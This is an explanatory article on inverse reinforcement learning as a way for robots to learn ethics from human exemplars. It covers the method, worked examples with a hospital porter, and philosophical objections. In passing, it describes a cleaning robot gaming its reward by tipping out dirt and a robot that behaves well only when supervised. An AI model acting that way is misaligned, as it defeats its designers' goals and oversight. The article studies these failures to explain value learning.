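# Learning robot ethics from ethical exemplars by inverse reinforcement learning: method, cultural bias and transfer to new situations

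## Background: teaching a robot by showing it what to do

Learning ethics from exemplars is a proposal within machine ethics, the study of how autonomous systems can come to behave ethically. A robot would watch a person who acts well (an exemplar), infer that person's values from their conduct, and then pursue the same values in its own work. The main formal method for inferring the values is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of algorithms that take a record of behaviour and search for a goal that would explain it. Computer scientists first wanted IRL for modelling people and animals and for teaching machines skills such as driving, and the idea of using it for ethics came later.

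The reason for the proposal is that nobody can write down every moral rule a robot will need. If a robot carries medicines round a hospital at night, its programmers can forbid it to bump into people or leave drugs unattended, but those rules don't cover a patient asleep on a trolley in the corridor. If they add a rule about sleeping patients, it still won't cover a family standing by the lift who have just had bad news.

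Instead of writing rules, programmers can give the robot a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and the robot tries to collect the highest total over time. The function can score situations the programmer never imagined, but it counts only what the programmer thought to include. In a common classroom example, a cleaning robot earns a point for each bit of dirt it picks up, so its best plan is to tip the dirt out and pick it up again. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of accidental exploitation among the reasons reward design is hard in practice.

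Even when people agree on which factors a reward function should include, it is hard to decide how much weight to give each one. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and doesn't change lanes too often, and trades these off without thinking about it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down the reward function for driving well. They reported that engineers usually adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. A parent teaches a teenager to drive by showing them how. Driving is also an easier case than ethics, because the list of things that matter in driving is fairly short and uncontroversial, while people disagree about what belongs on the list in ethics.

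### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning and IRL both describe the robot's world as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The hospital robot can illustrate each of them.

- The *states* are the situations the robot can be in, such as "outside Ward 3, carrying antibiotics, patient asleep ahead".
- The *actions* are what it can do there: go on, wait, turn back.
- The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. If the robot asks a visitor to step aside, the visitor usually will, but not always.
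- The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step from now and as 8.1 if it arrives in two.
- The *reward function* R gives the number that the robot tries to maximise.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. For example, "Wait whenever someone is asleep ahead" could be part of a policy. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)], where sₜ is the state at step t. The best policy has the highest value.

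Giving every state its own reward would take too long, so most work on IRL computes the reward from *features*, which are measurable properties of a situation. In the notation of Abbeel and Ng, the reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. Suppose the hospital robot has two features, minutes spent and patients woken, with weights of −1 and −10. The short route to the ward takes two minutes and wakes one patient, for a total of −12 (ignoring the discount). The long route takes six minutes and wakes nobody, for a total of −6, so the robot takes the long route. With a weight of −3 for waking a patient, the short route scores −5, so the robot takes it and wakes the patient. The robot's ethical behaviour therefore depends on the weight given to waking patients and on someone's decision to include that feature.

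The word "Markov" refers to the *Markov property*, the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that matters. Gammelli and colleagues build this into their definition of a state as the smallest set of variables that determines how a system will respond to future inputs, however it got to where it is. For a car on a road, position, heading and speed come close to meeting that definition, and it makes no difference whether the car arrived from the north or the south. Moral standards are harder to fit to this assumption because they can depend on past events. *AI Ethics* (Kasenberg, 2017), an essay by a graduate student working on how robots might learn norms, gives the example of rent. Whether a tenant has to pay today depends on whether the tenant has already paid this month, so a state that leaves out the earlier payment cannot represent the obligation.

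### Copying the action or inferring the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function. The program tries actions, receives rewards based on that function, and gradually learns a policy that produces high reward. Kasenberg compares this to training a puppy with treats.

IRL instead starts from *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of situations and what the *demonstrator* did in them, and infers a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. The *learner*, the robot or program being taught, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that performs well under the inferred reward.

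*Behaviour cloning* uses the same recordings more directly, without a reward. Engineers collect pairs of states and actions, choose a model such as a neural network, and adjust it until its actions match the demonstrator's. Programs learn to label photographs the same way, with pictures in place of situations and labels in place of actions.

Suppose a nurse on the night shift always takes the long route. A cloned policy would contain something like "turn left at the fire door". With IRL, we would conclude that this nurse considers waking a patient worse than walking for four extra minutes, because any weight below −4 on woken patients makes the long route better.

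Researchers expected the second kind of lesson to be more useful, partly because no set of demonstrations covers every situation. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot learning to cross a city quickly from routes that an expert drove. A clone that has learned to turn right at a certain junction has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited, whereas a learner that has inferred the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through unfamiliar streets. Cloning also compounds errors. A small mistake takes the robot slightly off the demonstrator's path, where it has seen fewer examples, so it makes a larger mistake and strays further. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that even a small change in how noisy the environment is will probably make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function remains as good as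 it was, provided someone extends it to any new states.

The other reason was that robots and people have different bodies. A robot on wheels cannot copy a nurse who takes the stairs, but it can still act on the nurse's priorities by using the lift. Gammelli and colleagues add that even where a robot could carry out the demonstrator's policy, that policy may be the wrong one for a robot with different capabilities.

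According to Abbeel and Ng, the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that later writers on IRL often echo. They tested part of this claim with a learner that moved around a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The grid was divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried rewards that the learner could not see, and 30 per cent of the learner's moves went in a random direction. By inferring a reward, the learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while a program that repeated the expert's action in each cell needed far more.

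The comparison somewhat favored the IRL learner, which had a full model of how the grid worked and a set of features that matched the layout of the rewards. The copying program moved at random whenever it landed in a cell where it had not seen the expert, which is about the crudest option. Less crude copiers, which learned a single way of acting for each block, did better at the start but never reached the expert's level, because that was too coarse. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a reward is a compact thing to learn when the right features are already provided. It doesn't test what happens when those features are missing or when the learner moves to a different grid.

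Researchers still use cloning. Gammelli and colleagues call it attractive because it is simple, effective and widely used, and many of the newest robot systems learn to map camera images and instructions directly to movements. To reduce the compounding of errors, researchers can let the robot act, record the states it reaches, ask the expert what to do in each one, and train again on the enlarged dataset. The drawback for ethics is that the robot has to get into a bad situation before anyone tells it what it should have done there.

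### From animal behaviour to human values

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page conference abstract, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem that IRL sets out to solve. The task is to find the reward function an agent is maximising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its surroundings. Russell was as interested in describing behaviour as in engineering. He suggested, as Arora and Doshi recount, that IRL could supply models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand.

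Ng and Russell published the first algorithms two years later, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They suggested using them to learn a skill from an expert or to find out what a natural system is optimising. They also encountered the problem that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which the field has worked on ever since. For example, the nurse's long route fits a weight of −5 on woken patients as well as it fits −500.

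Abbeel and Ng's algorithm guarantees that the learner will perform about as well as the demonstrator, judged by the demonstrator's own unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. That is enough for a car that stays on the same sort of road. It is less reassuring for ethics, where the aim is to apply the inferred values in new situations, because the reward itself then has to be roughly right.

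In the same paper, one author drove a simulated car along a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style he avoided collisions and kept to the right where he could; in the "nasty" style he hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced both styles, giving collisions a weight of about −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one. Nothing in IRL distinguishes good driving from bad, so any moral quality in the learner's behaviour has to come from the choice of demonstrator.

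Researchers extended the idea from skills to values in the 2010s. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) set out an agenda for making AI safe and useful, and proposed IRL as one way for a machine to acquire human values. In a talk two years later, Russell (2017) summarised the plan in three points: the robot's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible; it is initially uncertain what those values are; and the best evidence about them is how people behave. Russell's favourite example was a household robot that would know, without being told, not to cook the family cat.

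The third idea concerns human behaviour in general. But people don't always do what is right, and Kasenberg considered this reason enough to conclude that watching behaviour can't be the only way for a robot to learn moral norms, and expected even IRL enthusiasts to agree. Learning from exemplars is one response to this problem, since it limits whose behaviour the robot watches.

Only a minority of studies that combine reinforcement learning and machine ethics use this approach. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases for such studies published before January 2024. From 605 results they kept either 62 papers or 48 (the review gives both totals). Seven of these used IRL or a variant of it, which is about one in nine or one in seven, depending on the total. Thirteen used methods that pursue several rewards at once, typically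 one for the task and one for ethics, and fourteen used ordinary reinforcement learning.

Even seven may be too high a count. One of the seven concerns a robot chef that learns which meals its owner likes, and Vishwanath and colleagues remark that this looks more like learning a preference than learning anything ethical. They found only three papers in the whole collection in which a human expert or demonstrator supplied the ethics. However, their search required phrases such as "machine ethics" or "value alignment", so it would have missed research that teaches robots considerate behaviour under another name.

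Critics of the proposal object that demonstrations reflect the culture they come from, so a robot may learn one group's norms as if they were everyone's. They also object that values inferred from a limited set of situations may fail in other kinds of situations.

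## Who counts as an ethical exemplar, and what can be copied from one

An ethical exemplar is a person whom others take as a model of how to act well. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers values equally well from a careful driver and from one who aims for other cars, so a robot's ethics will depend heavily on whom its makers choose as exemplars.

An exemplar is more than a skilled expert. Anyone can measure a driver's skill by counting collisions and timing the journey, without sharing the driver's outlook. Kindness can't be measured this way. An observer can count the minutes a nurse spends on the long route and the patients who stay asleep, but those counts don't show whether letting the patients sleep was worth the time, which is what the robot needs to learn.

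People single out exemplars for acting better than usual, so the average member of a group isn't an exemplar either. If eight nurses out of ten take the short route and wake the patient, a robot trained on all ten will mostly learn to wake the patient.

Philosophers also write about an ideal agent who never errs. Rosalind Hursthouse, quoted in Stenseke's *Artificial virtuous agents* (2021), defines an action as right if and only if a virtuous agent would characteristically do it in the circumstances. The definition works even if this agent is imaginary, but IRL needs recordings of real people, who get tired and make mistakes.

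### Habit, judgement and admiration

Aristotle compared becoming good to learning a trade in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 340 BC. People become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and in the same way they become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. Practice can also make people worse, just as playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones.

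So a beginner needs some way of knowing which acts to practise. Aristotle called the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and thought it came only with experience, which is why young people lack it. Beginners therefore have to trust someone else's judgement before they can check it. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, quote his advice to heed the opinions of older and wiser people even when they offer no proof, because experience has taught them to see correctly.

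The philosopher Linda Zagzebski went further and built a whole moral theory on exemplars. *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (Zagzebski, 2010) starts from an account of how words like "gold" get their meaning. People talked about gold successfully for thousands of years without knowing its atomic structure, because they could point to a sample and mean whatever was the same stuff. Zagzebski proposed that "good person" works the same way. Speakers can point to Confucius or Francis of Assisi and mean people like that, without knowing beforehand what makes them good. People can investigate that later through biographies and psychological research.

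According to Zagzebski, people pick out exemplars through the emotion of admiration, which she considers generally trustworthy when it survives reflection and other people's criticism. She then defines the main moral terms by reference to the people admired:

- A virtue is a trait we admire in them.
- A good state of affairs is one they aim at.
- A right act is one they would judge the balance of reasons to favour.
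- A duty is something they would feel guilty for not doing.
- A good life is a life they desire.

Zagzebski's list, though not written about robots, is a useful guide to what a robot could learn by watching. IRL estimates what a demonstrator is aiming at, so the item it comes closest to capturing is the good state of affairs. A record of states and actions contains much less evidence of feelings of guilt or judgements about reasons.

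She also warned that an exemplar's reasons may not apply to other people, whose circumstances differ and who may have reasons of their own. A senior doctor might be right to let a family stay past visiting hours, but a robot might be wrong to do the same because it has no authority to make that decision.

### The proposal in *The Virtuous Machine*

Berberich and Diepold, at the Technical University of Munich, combined these ideas with IRL. They first argued that Aristotle's ethics suits machine learning better than rival theories do. Aristotle thought that every kind of living thing has a function and lives well by performing it excellently, and reinforcement learning is also based on goals. More importantly, he thought that people acquire virtue through experience. Utilitarianism shares with reinforcement learning the idea of maximising something, but Berberich and Diepold point out that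 the theory has no learning process. If practical wisdom concerns particular situations, programmers cannot write it as a list of general laws, so a machine would have to learn it from realistic data.

IRL fits virtue ethics less closely than they suggest. A utilitarian robot could also learn from experience which acts make people happy. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) also want machines based on virtue ethics, but they list IRL among the consequentialist methods, which judge actions by their outcomes.

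Berberich and Diepold propose that the machine should maximise *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for a life that goes well as a whole, which is broader than pleasure. They say the major challenge for their approach is specifying such a reward exactly. They describe three things that could shape it: people's reactions to the machine, the machine's reflection on its own past actions, and its observation of moral exemplars.

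With inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a robot can infer a moral reward from recordings of moral exemplars in many realistic situations. Abbeel and Ng had called this way of learning from demonstrators apprenticeship learning. Since nobody has to write the reward down, Berberich and Diepold expect fewer accidents like that of a cleaning robot that tips out dirt in order to collect it again.

They then consider the ancient biographer Plutarch, the Bible and reports about Muhammad as sources for the recordings, and suggest that each culture could vote for its own exemplars. But they conclude that such records are probably too few for a machine to learn from reliably, and that the situations in them are too unlike modern ones. Biographers also choose the striking deeds and omit the rest, whereas IRL needs data on what the person did in each situation, including ordinary ones.

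Their alternative is a modern "Plutarch", a crowd-sourced collection of recordings of many people's behavior in a set of benchmark situations. They accept that the volunteers will not always act well, but expect them to act better than in ordinary life because they will know they are being recorded.

This changes the proposal considerably, because nobody has singled out these volunteers as admirable, and the robot would be learning from ordinary people on their best behaviour. Some may act kindly on camera to look kind, and IRL could then infer that they also value being seen to help.

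The benchmark situations are also hard to reconcile with an argument Berberich and Diepold make elsewhere in the paper. When an elderly woman boards a full bus, they argue, deciding to offer her a seat is easy, and the harder part is noticing that she needs one. They criticise the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram, partly because it presents the moral choice ready-made. A benchmark largely does this for its volunteers too. Recordings of long stretches of ordinary work would show who notices such needs, but they would be far more expensive to collect.

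The paper reports no experiment, and Stenseke complains that it lacks the details anyone would need to build such a machine.

### Admiration as a formula

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, tried to state Zagzebski's theory precisely enough for a computer to use. They wrote their definitions in a formal logic that can express what an agent perceives, believes and intends, and did not use IRL.

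They first give every condition in the world a utility μ, a number that can change over time. An action's total utility ν is the utility of the conditions it starts, minus the utility of those it ends, added up over the steps until some horizon H:

ν(e, t) = Σ [ Σ μ(f, y) for each f that e starts − Σ μ(f, y) for each f that e ends ], summed over y from t+1 to H.

If an honest answer starts a condition worth 3 at each step and ends one worth 1, and the horizon is two steps away, its total utility is 4. The other definitions build on this number:

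- An agent *admires* someone else's past action if it is pleased and believes that the action's total utility was positive.
- An *exemplar*, for a given learner, is anyone whose actions it has admired at least n times.
- A *trait* is a type of action that someone has performed in at least m situations of the same general type.
- A *virtuous person* is an exemplar for at least n agents, and a *virtue* is a trait that at least n virtuous people share.

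The learner takes on an exemplar's traits by generalising. If the exemplar is honest with Jack and with Jill, the learner concludes that one should be honest with everyone. In the simulation, a second agent watched a seller truthfully describe one new item and one old item. When someone asked the second agent about another old item, it also told the truth. The program took 3.6 seconds to work this out.

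The method can copy a trait from two examples, far fewer than most machine learning needs, and it produces a rule that anyone can read. But the simulation did not test how the learner finds an exemplar, because the researchers specified at the start that the seller was one. Their definition of an exemplar counts admired actions but subtracts nothing for bad ones, so someone who did n kind things and a hundred cruel ones would qualify. The formula leaves out contempt, although the paper's summary of Zagzebski gives it a foundational role alongside admiration.

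The second agent learned a conditional form of honesty, which calls for saying what it believes to be true when it also believes that saying so has positive total utility. The trade-off between honesty and harm depends here on utilities that someone has supplied, whereas IRL would have to infer it from the exemplar's conduct.

Govindarajulu and colleagues do not specify where the utilities come from, although those utilities determine whom the learner admires. Stenseke objects that a learner that admires people for producing good consequences draws more on consequentialism than on virtue ethics.

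### Learning virtues without a person to copy

Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, prefers not to rely on exemplars because people may disagree sharply about who is virtuous and because imitation, in his view, captures only behaviour. His artificial agents learn from a reward that represents eudaimonia. A developer chooses what counts as doing well, such as receiving praise or giving food to others, and the program measures how much of it the agent achieves.

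Each virtue is a small neural network, or in the simplest version a single unit that compares a weighted input with a threshold. A courage unit might have a weight between −1 (cowardly) and +1 (reckless). An agent whose courage unit has a positive weight helps when another agent is in danger, despite the risk. The program then makes that choice more likely next time if the result increased the chosen good, and less likely if it didn't.

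Stenseke built such agents for *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022). He presents the work as the first technical implementation of artificial virtue in a moral simulation. The agents had to balance cooperation against self-interest to prosper, and they learned to handle the resulting cooperation problems.

Someone still has to choose the reward. Stenseke explicitly leaves the content of eudaimonia undecided, partly because different machines may need different goals. But exemplars were attractive because nobody could write that content down. An agent rewarded for receiving praise will learn to do whatever the agents around it praise, and a developer who chooses praise as the reward has made an ethical decision at least as large as choosing whom to imitate.

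### Does choosing an exemplar already require ethics?

Learning from exemplars can look circular, because the robot seems to need ethical knowledge before it can begin. The argument has three premises:

1. Before a robot can learn ethics from an exemplar, someone has to pick the exemplar out.
2. Picking out an exemplar requires knowledge of what is good.
3. The robot does not have this knowledge, which is why it needs an exemplar.

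These premises rule out the proposal only if the robot chooses the exemplars. Usually its designers would choose them, or the staff of the hospital where it works. The process is then not circular, because the ethical knowledge comes from people, just as a medical school relies on somebody to choose good teachers. This approach is worthwhile if recognising a good person is easier than writing down what makes them good, and it probably is. Abbeel and Ng could tell good driving from bad without being able to write a reward function for it.

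The claim that choosing an exemplar requires knowledge of goodness matters more for a household robot, which might have to choose for itself which family member to imitate. Zagzebski would deny that the choice requires a definition of goodness, since people could identify gold long before they had chemistry. She adds that not everyone has to be good at identifying exemplars. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't recognise an elm, but he could still talk about elms because other people can recognise them. A robot could similarly rely on others by asking the nurses on a ward whom they admire.

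However, Zagzebski also says that a whole community could admire the wrong people so consistently that even its idea of goodness was mistaken. Goodness is unlike water or gold in this way, since people cannot be wrong about most of what they call water. She answers that eyesight and memory are no more guaranteed to be reliable than admiration is, and that people can only use such faculties conscientiously. This answer is reasonable for a person, who can keep reflecting and listening to critics, but it helps less with a robot whose designers have already fixed its reward function.

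Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, doubts that admiration can come before moral concepts. He prefers an account based on Adam Smith, in which these concepts grow out of everyday life. If he is right, people already have some grasp of right and wrong when they begin to admire outstanding individuals, and a robot without that grasp could not simply start from admiration.

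A robot has no admiration to use for identifying exemplars unless someone programs a substitute. Govindarajulu and colleagues did this with utilities, which makes the approach circular, because anyone able to supply the right utilities could give them to the robot as its reward and do without the exemplar.

Stenseke raises a different worry about circularity, that defining virtues as the qualities of virtuous people tells us very little. Zagzebski can reply that pointing at people is only the first step, and that the definition becomes informative once someone discovers what those people have in common, as chemists did with samples of gold. IRL might contribute to that discovery in a small way, since it searches for the priorities that would explain an exemplar's choices.

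Even with a well-chosen exemplar, a machine that learns by imitation will be only as virtuous as the person it imitates. Stenseke attributes this objection to Bauer, who worries that such a machine could miss rules and principles that most people agree on. One remedy is to combine imitation with rules. Ghasemi and Crowley sketch a system in which a filter first blocks any action that breaks a non-negotiable rule, and a policy based on virtue or outcomes then chooses among the remaining actions.

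### Right conduct and right reasons

A robot could do everything the nurse does and still, by Aristotle's standard, not act virtuously. Aristotle contrasted virtue with crafts on this point. A well-made chair is good whatever its maker was thinking. A person acts justly only if they know what they are doing and choose it for its own sake, and Aristotle added that the act must come from a settled character. Applied to robots, the argument runs as follows:

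1. An act is virtuous only if the agent does it for the right reasons.
2. The same conduct can come from right reasons or wrong ones.
3. A robot that learns from recordings has access only to conduct.

It follows that the robot may copy what a virtuous person does without acquiring the virtue.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) support the second premise with an example in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. Three people are each deciding whether to buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. One donates because people are dying, another because it makes them look good, and the third because most doctors have brown eyes. All three make the same donation, but only the first has responded to the situation correctly.

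People who take a functional view of morality reject the first premise. Berberich and Diepold use "moral" as AI researchers use "intelligent", to describe what a system does. If people could not tell a machine's moral behaviour from a human's, they would call the machine moral for all practical purposes. *Bounded Morality* (2026) offers an even simpler model, in which virtue is a learned policy that maps situations directly to actions without planning. Such a policy is quick when time is short, but sensitive to changes in context.

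This reply is strong in the hospital corridor case, because the patient sleeps just as well whatever the robot's reasons. A hospital buying a robot could accept the reply even though it treats virtue as a craft, a view Aristotle would have rejected.

But reasons also affect what someone does next, and that is harder to set aside on the functional view. One nurse takes the long route because patients need sleep, and another takes it because the supervisor is watching. Their recordings look the same whenever the supervisor is there. A robot that inferred the second nurse's motive would start waking patients as soon as it was unsupervised. So even someone who cares only about conduct has a reason to care about motives, unless the recordings cover every kind of situation the robot will meet.

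Reasons also matter for accountability, which Berberich and Diepold regard as the most pressing challenge for their proposal. A machine that follows duties can cite the duty, but one that has learned virtues could only describe how experience formed them. If it learned them in a neural network, people would find it almost impossible to extract reasons they could understand.

IRL weakens the third premise somewhat, because it infers an aim from conduct. If a robot has learned a weight of −10 for waking a patient, its makers can cite that weight to explain why it took the long route. Knoks and Slavkovik find two difficulties with using a reward as a reason. An action usually has several reasons for and against it, while a reward is a single number. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and it isn't obvious that they can always be added together.

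A weighted sum of features partly addresses the first difficulty, because minutes and woken patients remain separate terms until the robot adds them up. It does not address the second. Fixed weights are open to much the same criticism that Knoks and Slavkovik make of another method, which ranks values in a fixed order even though a consideration that matters less in one situation may matter more in another.

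Noothigattu and colleagues applied IRL to Pac-Man, which normally awards 200 points for eating a frightened ghost. They wanted a player that left ghosts alone, so they collected demonstrations of that behaviour and inferred a reward from them. The inferred reward weighted eating ghosts at about −0.97 and clearing all the dots at about +0.55. Another program then switched between the policy based on this reward and one trained to score points. Pac-Man could do well without eating ghosts.

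Knoks and Slavkovik argue that nobody is justified in calling the learned policy moral. The inferred reward mixes the wish to win with the intended prohibition, so there is no separate moral standard for judging the policy. Almost any exemplar would present the same problem. A kind nurse, for example, also wants to finish the shift on time. To separate the moral part of the reward, a designer would already have to know which features are moral.

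Their demand for a separate standard may be too strict for this proposal. They set virtue and vice aside as less relevant to machine ethics, but a follower of Aristotle might not want the separation, because a good person's desires are supposed to agree with what is right. However, a good person has learned which desires to keep, and nothing in the Pac-Man experiment corresponds to that learning.

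Ghasemi and Crowley suggest treating a virtue as a disposition of the whole policy that persists when incentives, partners or contexts change. They would test for it by reversing the rewards or replacing the agents the robot works with, then checking whether the robot still behaved well. The nurse who acts for the supervisor's benefit would fail such a test once the supervisor left. Ghasemi and Crowley allow imperfect exemplars, including human demonstrations and simple programs that give only rough guidance, such as avoiding clearly harmful actions. The robot is supposed to refine what it learns from these exemplars through its own interactions.

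Ghasemi and Crowley's paper is a research plan and reports no results, so nobody yet knows how well robots trained this way would do on the test. Passing it would also not show what reasons a robot acts on. One of the methods they recommend penalises a policy for straying from a template of virtuous behaviour, and a large enough penalty would keep the robot honest under almost any incentive, even if nothing in it corresponded to valuing honesty. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether all such guidance must be reduced to a single reward number, and suggest that if it must, the problem may be with standard reinforcement learning.

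## How a reward function is inferred from conduct

Suppose a hospital porter carries blood samples to the laboratory at night. One route takes two minutes and passes a patient asleep on a trolley, and another takes five minutes and passes nobody. The porter takes the longer route on nine trips out of ten. Anyone watching would conclude that the porter cares about the patient's sleep, but a robot needs a number for how many minutes of walking an undisturbed patient is worth.

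Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function under which the porter's conduct would be sensible. The main algorithms define "sensible" differently, which changes the inferred reward a good deal.

If each minute subtracts 1 from the porter's score and disturbing the patient subtracts w, the quiet route scores −5 and the short route scores −2 − w.

### Ng and Russell's constraints

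The constraints in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* are based on the strictest assumption, that the demonstrator always chooses the best available action. If we leave aside the tenth trip, the quiet route must therefore score at least as well as the short one. This gives −5 ≥ −2 − w, so the penalty w is at least 3. The porter's conduct sets no upper limit on w.

Most conduct is a sequence of actions with uncertain results, so the general condition has to count what happens later. Suppose the demonstrator takes action a₁ in every state (relabelling the actions makes this true of any fixed policy). Let R list the reward of each state, and let P with a subscript be the table of transition probabilities for an action. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the condition roughly as follows:

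1. A state is worth its own reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the demonstrator goes next, so V = R + γP_{a₁}V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. The demonstrator is acting optimally if no other action a leads to better next states, so P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV in every state. The reward for the present state appears on both sides and cancels.
3. Putting the first line into the second gives (P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

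R is the only unknown in the last line, and the inequalities are linear in R, so a standard linear-programming solver can handle them. Many reward functions can satisfy the inequalities, so Ng and Russell added two preferences to choose one, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes. The first favors rewards that make the demonstrator's action better than the next-best action by as wide a margin as possible, within a cap on the size of rewards. The second favors small rewards by subtracting a penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards, which tends to leave most states with no reward.

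In the porter example, the margin is w − 3. If engineers cap w at 10 and subtract a penalty of λw from the margin, any λ below 1 gives w = 10, and any λ above 1 gives w = 3. The porter's conduct establishes only that w is at least 3, so a hospital using this method to estimate how much the porter values a patient's sleep would get a number determined mostly by its engineers' settings.

Later versions keep this structure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) writes the margin and the penalty as a convex problem, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a soft-margin form, which allows the demonstrator to break a constraint but penalizes the violation. Under the strict form, a porter who sometimes took each route would have to value them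 equally, which happens only at w = 3. The soft form can instead treat the porter's tenth trip as a small violation.

### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng set an easier target. Their learner tries to bring about the same things as the demonstrator, on average, and the reward is only a means to that. They measure what a policy brings about by its *feature expectations*, the discounted totals of each feature that it produces:

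μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)]

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy is θ · μ(π), where θ lists the weights. (Abbeel and Ng write the weights as w, which here stands for the porter's penalty.)

We can treat each of the porter's trips as one decision and ignore the discount. On average, a trip takes the porter 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7 minutes and disturbs 0.1 patients, so the porter's feature expectations are (4.7, 0.1). A robot that always took the quiet route would have (5, 0). The gap between them is (0.3, −0.1), with a length of about 0.32.

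This gap limits how much worse the robot can do than the porter. The difference between their scores is θ · (μ_robot − μ_porter), which can't exceed the length of θ multiplied by the length of μ_robot − μ_porter. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that the length of θ is at most 1. The robot's score must therefore lie within 0.32 of the porter's whatever the porter's weights are, so nobody needs to know them. This guarantee holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of minutes and disturbed patients alone.

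To find a policy with a small gap, their algorithm goes round a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, plan with those weights, add the resulting policy to the collection, and go back to step 2.

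At the end, a designer can pick a policy that performs acceptably from the collection by inspection, or the program can choose a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the averages close to the demonstrator's. In the driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection.

They also proved how many recordings are enough. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum score of 10, about 1,750 recordings guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the learner scores within 1 point of the demonstrator. This number covers the worst case, and their driving experiment used only one recording for each style.

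Oddly, when the loop is run on the porter, the signs of the weights depend on the first policy. Suppose that policy always takes the short route, with feature expectations (2, 1). The weights that best separate the porter from it are about +0.95 for each minute and −0.32 for each disturbed patient, as though the porter enjoyed walking. Planning with these weights gives the quiet route. The porter's averages lie on the line between those of the two policies, so the program stops and mixes the policies nine to one. If the first policy always takes the quiet route, the signs are reversed, as though the porter disliked walking and enjoyed disturbing people, but the program ends with the same mixture.

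Both runs reproduce the porter's behavior perfectly, but neither recovers the porter's values. A robot that used the first set of weights in another building would take the longest route available.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens when the list of features is incomplete. They show that the learner's performance then falls short by an amount proportional to the largest reward the features miss. They call this decline graceful, which is accurate when the features miss only a slight preference about lanes. But if the list leaves out whether a grieving family is standing by the lift, the missing reward may be larger than the reward from all the listed features combined.

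### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many mixtures of behaviour can produce the same averages, and some of them favour particular paths for no reason that the recordings support. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the most evenly spread mixture that still matches the demonstrator's averages, which is the one with the highest entropy. When actions have certain results, this leads to a simple formula for the probability of a trajectory ζ:

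P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Here f_ζ is the total of each feature along the trajectory, and Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by about 2.7. The demonstrator can make mistakes under this model, but mistakes that lose more reward are rarer.

The program looks for the weights that make the recordings most probable. At each step it compares the average features in the recordings with the averages its current weights predict. If the porter disturbs fewer patients than predicted, it lowers the weight on disturbance. It stops when the averages match, and Abbeel and Ng's bound then also applies.

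The predicted averages take the most computation, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. To avoid listing every path, Ziebart and colleagues' program works backwards from the destination, adding up exponentiated rewards to get the probability of each action in each state. It then works forwards from the start to calculate how often those actions would lead to each state.

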